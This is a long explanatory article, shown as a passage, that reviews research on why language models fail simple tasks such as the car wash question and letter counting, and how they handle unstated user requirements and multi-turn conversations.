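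The models often mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. GPT-5.5 did this 21.7% of the time and GLM-5.1 44.0%. When Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact alone, without the story and the numbers, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of cases.

That is less informative than it looks, because the models' answers in these cases had already mentioned the problem. Re-asking after answers that never mentioned it would be more interesting, but Wu and colleagues did not do this. The problem was missing from 32.4% of GPT-5.5's answers.

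In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) examined the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing a prompt) of two open-weight models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the hidden constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the signal the probe detected only weakly predicted which answer the model favoured.

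They then copied activations from a prompt that stated the condition into the model while it processed a prompt that didn't. Qwen3-14B moved strongly towards the right answer, while GPT-OSS-20B hardly moved at all. The Qwen3-14B result fits the idea that a model can register a condition without using it. The probe results are weaker evidence. The experiment used an earlier set of scenarios, and if the two versions of each scenario also differed in length or style, the probe could have detected those differences instead of the condition.

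### Whether more information repairs the answer

It's not obvious that users can help by supplying knowledge the model already has. Jo's first study tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 trials for each set of instructions. With no instructions, the model was never right. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding a user profile that specified what car she drove and said it was parked in her driveway raised the score to 30%.

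A template with no facts about the user worked much better. It had the model answer under four headings (Situation, Task, Action and Result), a format known as STAR in job interview advice. The model was right 85% of the time with the template alone and 95% of the time with the profile added. The gap between 30% and 85% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 85% and 95% is only two trials.

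Jo's explanation is that the template makes the model write down the goal before it reaches a conclusion. In all 17 successful trials with the template alone, the Task line was about getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it was about the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, that sentence is part of the context for every later word.

The template worked much less well inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave it to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials of a verification run. When Jo put the same template inside the instructions of a real product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of rules, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

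Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion first. One answer from a separate manual test began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four headings, and ended by telling the user to drive the car there. This explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing only those instructions. The long prompt also asked for short answers and told the model to play a job candidate, either of which might have affected the answers. The follow-up had no trials without the template, so we can't tell how much of the perfect score was due to the template and how much to the newer model.

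The template doesn't work on every model either. A third study, *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. With the template, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in every sampled trial, whether or not it could reason first. With the profile alone, it recommended walking in 85% to 100% of trials. Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to look for the answer before Qwen3-8B had written it. This second model detected "walk" in 15 of 22 trials, including five of the six that ended with "drive", compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. The sample is small, but it suggests that Qwen3-8B leans towards walking early on and that its reasoning only occasionally overturns this.

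CORE-100 offers more encouraging evidence that users can help. Li and colleagues added a clause to each scenario that stated the condition but not the answer, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. All ten models then chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Llama 4 Scout rose from 80% to 97%, while models that had rarely missed the condition had little room to improve. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the information in the added clause.

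The apparent conflict with the 30% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with the user's profile may come from differences in the model, the format and the kind of information. The profile gave the car's location and left the model to work out why that mattered, whereas the clause added in CORE-100 stated the obstacle itself. This suggests that users who know a field help most by stating the fact that decides the case, and that accurate background may help much less, even in large amounts. But to do this, users must foresee what the model will overlook, and hardly anyone would think to explain that the car has to be at the car wash.

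General advice to the model would avoid that difficulty, but it rarely helped when Li and colleagues tested it. They tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a gain in selectivity that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which was a rise of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions made it slightly worse, because it began to apply more conditions that weren't there.

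A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but barely changed the model's accuracy when the condition applied. In a test without the edited versions, the instruction would have seemed harmless.

The same problem affects the more hopeful results on prompting. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible greatly improved its SaliTrap score. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Jo never asked about a gift card, so the template may have worked partly by making Claude more likely to recommend driving in general. The Task lines are some evidence against this, since they named the car in all the trials that succeeded and in none that failed.

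### Whether the question is fair

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent. An obvious objection is that the question is strange, because nobody who wants to wash a car seriously wonders whether to leave it behind. The question also omits where the car is, so a charitable listener might suppose that it is already at the car wash, or that the person wants to go and look at the queue.

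The blog post *The Car Wash Test* bases a reply on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which describe what speakers and listeners normally expect of each other. If the user mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the ordinary case, in which the user is with the car and the car can be driven. But the maxims can also support the opposing argument, because listeners expect a question to have a point, and this one has a point only if walking is a real possibility.

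The experiments are more helpful than Grice here. If models were making a charitable guess about where the car is, their explanations should mention it, but the explanations Wunderlich collected were mostly about distance and fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 did suggest walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there. Telling the models where the car is should also fix the problem, but they still failed most of Jo's trials with the car in the driveway. And no charitable reading of the question makes it possible to return a rental car by walking to the agency.

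The survey is a better reason for caution. If 28.5% of people also choose to walk, GPT-5's seven out of ten is an ordinary human score. But some respondents were probably not paying attention, since they had two buttons and little reason to think. The result would have been the same 71.5% if 57% of them had pressed a button at random and everyone else had been right. The trained, paid raters for CORE-100 respected the condition in 96.5% of their judgments, although the selection of scenarios raised that figure. Some people surely do choose to walk because the distance is short, and the similarity between human and model errors may be related to the models' training data.

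The original question is now too famous to be a good test. On a later page of answers from Opper, GPT-5.4 chose to drive and explained that the car needs to be at the wash. Another model's answer on that page mentioned the "car wash test" and the models that had passed it. A single answer from GPT-5.4 is weak evidence, but the model was right less than half the time on the less familiar presence scenarios in CORE-100. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers would have to test such models on new scenarios, with and without the condition stated, to find out whether they have overcome the failure.

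## How training makes models strong at some tasks and weak at others

In the car wash question, the short distance pushed most models towards walking, an association they presumably learned from text in which people walk to nearby places. Models learn first by predicting the next token of existing text, and later by practising on tasks, many with answers a computer can check. Both stages give a model far more practice on some tasks than on others, and the amount of practice has little to do with how hard people find a task.

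### Common answers and common tasks

A model that predicts text well has learned which text is common. That helps with writing, but it can cause mistakes on tasks with one right answer, where it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this idea to predict where models would fail. They expected a model to do better when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text and, to a smaller extent, when the input is likely text.

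Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is how probable an output is given the input, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If only one output fits, the first factor is zero for all the others, so the second makes no difference. But a model's estimates are never perfect, so some wrong outputs also seem to fit a little. Suppose the model estimates that the right answer fits twice as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is five times as common. The wrong answer then comes out 2.5 times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it did this multiplication, not that it actually does.

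One test of this used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The 13-place version, rot-13, is popular on web forums for hiding spoilers. A 12-place shift is no more complex but is over 100 times rarer in web text. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning". Given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

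To vary the answer while keeping the task the same, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. They also compared common and rare rules for Pig Latin, a word game that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". GPT-4's accuracy fell in each case:

| Task | What varied | Common version | Rare version |
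|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

The low scores don't mean much on their own, because McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and looked for tasks on which the models would make errors. The difference between the two columns matters more.

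These tasks have one right answer, but the same reasoning suggests what happens when a user leaves something out. For example, the accountant's request for first-quarter sales fits a January table and an April table about equally well. The first factor doesn't distinguish between them, so the model would produce the more common one.

### What training for reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model. Its training included a large amount of reinforcement learning, so next-token prediction was no longer the only major influence on it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

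Rare tasks were much less difficult for o1 than for earlier models. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters, a far less common task, with 99.9% accuracy. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On the cipher task, it ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

The near-perfect scores also hid a remaining difference between common and rare tasks. The model wrote far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones. At first it sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but when every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters too, it did substantially better at alphabetical order.

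This evidence shows that a test can be too easy to reveal a remaining weakness, which is a reason to be careful when a new model scores 100% on an old list of failures. It doesn't give an error rate for a model of late 2026.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Common answers can also mislead newer models, as experiments with famous puzzles show. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he rides out on Monday instead, no trick is needed, because three days after Friday is Monday.

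In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 such pairs by changing a few words in each riddle to remove the trick. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
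| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Averaged over both versions, the models were right 67.9% of the time and the people 65.8%, so a single overall score would have made them look almost the same. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

The obvious explanation is that the models had memorised the originals. Fascendini and colleagues tested this by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence than the gap in scores because it links the errors to particular texts the models had memorised.

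The altered riddles are a little unfair because many still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests a trick when there is none. But people given the same wording gave a trick answer to only 11.6% of them, while the models did so for 49.7%.

A bigger limitation is that none of the models could reason at length before answering, which might well have helped. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly. The effect also appears outside this set of riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes eleven models confidently repeating memorised solutions to altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles.

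### Why letters are hard to count

Unlike the riddles, letter counting is hard partly because models receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters. Before training, a program builds a vocabulary of tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs together most often, so common words and word parts end up as single tokens. The word "strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each token, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two "r"s. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this is why models used to give confident wrong answers about the number of "r"s in "strawberry".

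But models do learn how tokens are spelled, presumably from text that spells words out. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2023 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. So a model can access the letters even though it reads tokens. To count them, it has to recall the spelling and then keep count, and it often can't manage both when it answers immediately.

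Researchers disagree about how much tokens matter. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models. The best, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but found the position of its first or last occurrence only 63% to 65% of the time. Counting errors were only weakly related to how a word was split into tokens and depended more on the word's length and the number of letters to count. Tokens mattered more for finding positions, and models did worse when the letter was inside a long token.

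*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) attributes a larger role to tokens. It reports tests of eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. With reasoning switched off, the models gave the correct length for 97.7% of English words that were a single token, but for only 46.2% of words that took six or more. With reasoning switched on, the drop between these two groups was smaller, from 100% to 75%.

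Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so length could explain those figures. A better test compares English words with random strings of the same lengths. Random strings contain few common letter sequences, so they break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons between English and random text across their models and tasks, and found a significant difference in 25. The random text was easier in 23 of those, probably because the tokenizer packs the familiar letter sequences of English words into long tokens.

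Larger models do better on letter tasks. Among three Qwen3.5 models given four examples, accuracy at counting characters rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 95.8% with 27 billion. But when Larni and colleagues asked models for the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model was right only 6.75% of the time. A one-line program does this perfectly, so a model that can run code can easily avoid the problem if it uses that ability.

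Asking a commercial chatbot how many "r"s are in "strawberry" no longer reveals much about whether it can count letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models could answer correctly by November 2025 but still made mistakes on slight variations, and it presents signs that companies had trained recent models on the question. In April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could now answer correctly, but users soon found that it still failed on "cranberry", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026). In June, Google's AI summaries still stated that "Google" contains the letter "p", according to Yank-Jacobs's *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026).

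In September, ChatGPT's voice feature insisted that "seventeen" has three "e"s, even after spelling the word out. The feature said it ran on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1 (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*). This case shows that a company's newest model isn't always the one answering. People share such examples because they are funny, so we can't use them to estimate how often the best models miscount.

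### A small model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

A commercial model's failures are hard to trace to its training because companies rarely publish the data. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small model from scratch on data he generated.

The model learned the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, and each later token names the tile that moves next. He generated a million random starting boards, solved them with an ordinary program, and trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in these solutions.

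The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the moves the program would have chosen. It can't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training data covered about one in ten million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence gave no sign that they were wrong.

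Shuffling almost never produces an easy board. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The expected number of these in a million training boards is about one third, so there is roughly a 70% chance that the model never started from one.

The training data still included nearly solved positions, because every solution passes through one just before the last move. But these positions always came after a long series of earlier moves, never as the first 16 tokens of a sentence. A person would see the same board in both cases. The model had evidently learned a procedure that worked from typical starting boards but not from a nearly solved one.

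Bhatia points out that people show the opposite pattern, since a learner who can solve the hardest boards can also solve the easiest. People expect the same of models, so uneven performance confuses them. The model in this example is far simpler than a commercial one, which learns from varied text and then gets further training, so the example doesn't prove that commercial models fail the "strawberry" or car wash question for the same reason. But it does show that training data alone can make a model's performance uneven in this way, even when the model does far more than repeat memorised answers.

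### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning adds a second source of unevenness. In a simple version, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its score is above the average for that problem, and less likely if it is below.

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p*, so that its average score is also *p*. A right answer is then 1 − *p* above the average, and a wrong one is *p* below it. The average distance from the mean, which indicates how much the model can learn from an attempt, is

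*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.5 when the model solves the problem half the time, about 0.02 when it solves it once in a hundred tries, and zero when it always or never solves it. Trainers therefore need many problems that the model sometimes solves, and an easy, reliable way to check the answers.

Mathematics and programming suit training that relies on automatic checking, since a program can check answers, code and formal proofs millions of times. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of this kind of training, describes o1 as particularly strong in mathematics, coding and scientific problems.

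Much of what people know from their work is neither written down nor checkable by a program. If nobody has recorded that a certain client hates long reports, no model can learn it by predicting text, and no program can check whether a report suits that client. Companies can pay people to rate answers, but ratings are slow and expensive, and raters with good taste may still disagree. Raters outside a firm also can't tell whether a report breaks the firm's unwritten rules. Using a second model to grade answers is cheaper but can fail badly, as Li and colleagues found when they used GPT-5.4 as the grader.

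In late 2025 Karpathy argued that this difference explains much of the unevenness. He said models improve fastest where a computer can verify the result, and that progress elsewhere depends on weaker methods or on skills that happen to carry over. A proper test would compare tasks that are equally difficult and equally common in text but differ in how easily a program can check them. The available evidence is less direct, but it fits Karpathy's account: models have improved more slowly on COGGYM's everyday judgments than on mathematics and coding. However, COGGYM measures agreement with people rather than accuracy, so the rates of improvement are hard to compare.

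Letter counting shows that models can stay weak at a task even when its answers are easy to check. A program can produce unlimited counting problems and check every answer instantly, yet models remained bad at them for years. The same is true of the ActiveVision pictures, which a program draws from shapes, so the correct answers are known. A skill is easy to train when its answers are easy to check, but a company still has to decide that the skill is worth training, and there is far more demand for working code than for counting letters. Karpathy's account is therefore better at explaining why mathematics and code improved so much than at predicting which of the remaining tasks will fail.

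### Errors that people share with models

People, like models, sometimes seem to match patterns instead of reasoning. In 2026, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* compared 46 models and 142 people on questions about short everyday scenes. In one scene, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but people and models often still choose "warmer".

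Changing a detail that shouldn't matter can have an even larger effect. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said that it would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when it was stew. People were also twice as likely to think that knocking over an empty teapot would make a table wet as knocking over an empty jar, and the models showed the same tendency.

People chose the right answer 71% of the time. Gemma-4-31B did about as well, while GPT-5.2 reached 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

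Some of these errors may be sensible guesses about what the writer meant. If a story mentions stew and then a stove, a listener can reasonably assume, by the ordinary conventions of conversation, that somebody is about to heat the stew. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) makes a similar point about another set of questions, which gave both people and weaker models trouble when they invited a reasonable inference. Such guesses can't fully explain the error about the empty teapot, since the writer states that it is empty.

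*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* also looked inside a smaller model, Gemma-4-12B, whose errors were the most similar to people's. It compared two groups of attention heads, which are parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. One group responded mainly to the particular objects in a scene, such as a painting or a mountain, and the other mainly to relations, such as "north of". Switching off the object heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

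This shows that the model's resemblance to people depends on how it processes particular objects, as one would expect from pattern matching. It doesn't show that people's brains, or the more accurate models, work this way. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 resembled people less because they avoided many of the errors people made.

So a failure caused by a one-word change isn't enough to show that a system can't reason, unless we say the same about people. People and models may fail on different questions because they have learned different patterns. The models had memorised many of the riddles and most of the people probably hadn't, so removing the trick misled only the models. But both people and models associate stew with stoves, people from experience and models from text.

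### When "outside the training data" predicts a failure

People often explain a model's mistake by saying that the task was outside its training data. This can be a real explanation, but it can also just restate that the model failed, particularly when nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what the data contained.

Taken literally, the claim that models fail on anything outside their training data predicts far too many failures. The model solved nearly all of Bhatia's 3,000 test boards without needing any of them in its training data. A looser version, that models can handle new combinations of familiar things, fits these successes. But almost any task is a combination of familiar things, so this version hardly rules anything out. For example, the almost solved board appeared in the training data as the end of a solution but not as the start of one, so someone who already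 knows the result can choose whichever description fits.

The explanation is useful when someone measures how common a task is before looking at the model's answers, because the results can then contradict it. McCoy and colleagues estimated how often different ciphers appear in web text and predicted that models would do worse on the rarer ones. Bhatia could calculate that easy boards were almost certainly rare in his data. Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model remembered a riddle, which predicted both its success on the original and its errors on the altered version.

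Less familiar input is sometimes easier for models. Where Larni and colleagues found a difference between random strings and English words, models mostly did better on the random strings, even though these are much less familiar. Familiarity is therefore only one influence on difficulty, and knowing how a system represents its input can matter more.

Models recognised that one person can't carry a sofa much more often than they recognised that a car has to be at the car wash. This may be because people write about heavy furniture more often than about bringing the car along, which hardly anyone needs to mention. Nobody has yet measured this, but researchers could count how often each kind of condition appears in a public collection of web text, then test whether models trained on that text miss the rarer ones more often.

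## What a model does when the request leaves out what the user knows

The car wash question leaves out a fact that everyone knows, so a model could in principle supply it. The accountant's request for first-quarter sales leaves out a fact about one firm, that its fiscal year starts in April, so a model without that information has to guess.

### Guessing what the user means

We can treat the guess as an inference about which task the user has in mind, using Bayes' rule again:

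P(task | context) ∝ P(context | task) × P(task)

The second-to-last factor is how likely someone with that task is to write what this user wrote. The last factor is how common the task is among people who make such requests.

Suppose that 80% of the people who ask for a table of first-quarter sales want January to March, and 20% want April to June. A model that always picks the likelier reading gives four people in five what they want and fails the rest every time. Now the accountant adds that the auditors are coming in April for the year-end. Suppose that 45% of the people who want April to June would mention something like this, compared with 5% of the others, so the remark is nine times likelier under the intended reading. The probability of that reading becomes

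0.2 × 0.45 / (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.13 ≈ 0.69

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.95. But remarks that both groups make equally often, such as that the table is for the sales director, would leave it at 0.2, no matter how many the message included.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation is an illustration, not a measured mechanism inside a model. It does help explain why a more skilful model may not give the accountant a better table. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split performance into working out what the user intends and carrying it out. If the model picks each reading as often as it is probable, and only the intended table is any use, then

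P(useful answer) = P(intended reading) × P(doing that task well)

If the model has a 0.2 chance of reading the request as the user intended, improving its skill from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of a useful answer only from 0.18 to about 0.20. Adding the remark about the auditors raises that chance to 0.62 with no change in skill.

Liu and colleagues argue that training encourages this kind of guessing. Companies train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model that lacks information tends to make up a plausible task for a typical user and respond to that.

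### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Models guess some unstated requirements very well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For example, a developer building a travel adviser may not specify whether it should warn about the weather or remind people about visas.

Each job had 20 plausible requirements, some from existing prompts and some suggested by a model, and at least one of three people considered each requirement important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 in rotation, so every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others. Automatic checks then measured how often the answers met each requirement when it was stated and when it was left out.

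When a request left out a requirement, answers met it 22.6% less often on average, and 93.1% less often in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the three models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so for 70.7% of formatting requirements but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular situations. The inference account predicts roughly this difference, because most readers like a summary at the top, whereas a weather warning matters only on some trips.

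Developers don't seem good at telling which requirements they need to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left those requirements out.

A model may also stop guessing unstated requirements correctly after an update. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

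Not every missed requirement in this study is a mistake, because two of the three people may not have cared about it. The models are also old, and newer ones may guess better, just as o3-mini guessed better than Llama.

### Facts that arrive one message at a time

Users often start with a vague request and add the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this timing matters by splitting complete tasks from existing tests into small pieces, which they called shards.

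One of the tasks is a grade-school math problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Each later message adds at most one fact, such as his target or the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting would say three hours and then have to abandon that answer when the last fact arrives.

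Laban and colleagues compared how 15 models performed when they received all the facts in one message and when they received them gradually. In the gradual setting, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which fact to reveal next. The tests covered six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten conversations for each task and setting. Every model did worse on every kind of task in the gradual setting, and the average loss was 39% of the single-message score.

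When the researchers put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the shards' wording wasn't the main problem. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could make a new attempt after every message and got credit for its best one, as Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributes most of the loss to unreliability. Aptitude, the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same task, fell by only 16%, while unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. These figures are hard to interpret because four of the six kinds of task are scored only as right or wrong. A model that solves such a task in all ten conversations has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the task in only five, its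 aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. The measure therefore counts the whole decline in this example as unreliability, whatever caused it. The small fall in aptitude does show that the models could still solve many of these tasks in some conversations.

The models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier answers. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Reducing the randomness in how the models chose tokens helped a lot with single messages but little in conversations.

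A further test shows that the earlier conversation itself lowered GPT-4o's score. The model scored 90.9% when all the pieces of the request came in one message and 59.1% when they came separately. When the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every fact, the model scored only 76.6%. It had the same facts as in the single-message version, but the conversation also included its earlier failed attempts.

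The set-up is somewhat artificial, since few people reveal their requirements in five tiny pieces. But when Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two. The simulated user was also unusually passive, as Liu and colleagues point out, and didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. A real user who saw "three hours" might object at once. But real users also change their minds, which could make the losses larger.

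### Newer models in long conversations

The 2025 results predate GPT-5, and later models have improved only partly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Liu and colleagues found a larger loss for GPT-5.2. They used the four kinds of task with right and wrong answers and put the shards in a logical order, so that a confusing sequence couldn't cause the errors. They also tried a remedy in which a language model, the "mediator", rewrites the conversation as one complete request for GPT-5.2 to answer.

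| GPT-5.2, correct answers | One message | Several messages | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 83.2% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| Database queries | 96.3% | 49.4% | 64.5% |
| Software commands | 90.2% | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| Grade-school math | 94.5% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from an average of 94.7% to 60.8%.

After the user's first message, the context lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models therefore can't solve the problem, but their own remedy suggests that missing information is no longer the main problem by the last message. Their mediator rewrites the conversation using only the conversation itself and some general rules, such as gathering the facts the user gave and ignoring the assistant's replies. If this recovers much of the loss, the conversation must already have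 contained most of the necessary facts. Another model derived the rules from five practice examples of each kind of task, which came from the same test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

A memory tool that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to only 56.5%, whereas rewriting raised it to 73.9%, so the models hadn't simply forgotten the facts. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared seven ways of retrieving outside documents and found that models still did worse over several turns with every one.

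Real conversations show a similar decline, though its cause is harder to identify. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 after it, but the later questions may have been harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Its conversations consist of separate requests that build on one another, which are easier to handle than a single request split into fragments. The grading model also had no access to the evidence from earlier requests, so grading errors may explain some of the drop.

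Training can reduce the loss considerably. The models in *Found in Conversation* (2026) lost at least 31% when math problems arrived in pieces, and a self-teaching method recovered 75% to 100% of that loss, but it made the smallest model worse at problems given in a single message. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, Li et al. (2026) rewarded a model both for being right and for holding back when it couldn't yet answer, and its score rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. So the loss seems to depend heavily on what companies train for.

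When a conversation goes wrong, the simplest remedy for users is to have the model summarise all the requests so far and then to start a new conversation with that summary, as Laban's team recommends.

### When the documents contain everything

Attaching the right documents would solve the problem if missing facts were the only difficulty. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks, all written by experts. The material is invented, altered or too obscure for a model to have learned much about it in training. It includes the legal system of a fictional country and the manual for a made-up drone fleet. Each set contains everything a model needs for its tasks.

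A model solved less than 1% of the tasks without the material. Ten leading models that were given it still failed most of the tasks, solving 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1% and the newer GPT-5.2 at 18.1%.

A model can read a manual correctly and still not use it properly. In one case, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly noticed that the manual contains no such command and refused to use it. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual requires, and it didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, though the user had given both.

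The strict scoring probably makes the answers look worse than they were. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks, and a model gets credit only if it passes them all. A model that passed each check 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all 16.6 about 17% of the time. A failed answer may therefore be mostly right, though a procedure that leaves out the airspace clearance could still be useless. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and human reviewers found its judgments accurate in over 90% of a sample of 100.

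Dou and colleagues then classified the failures, many of which had several causes. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the material, and 60% to 66% involved misusing it. The models rarely refused to answer, and when they did, it was usually on the grounds that information was missing. More reasoning helped a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

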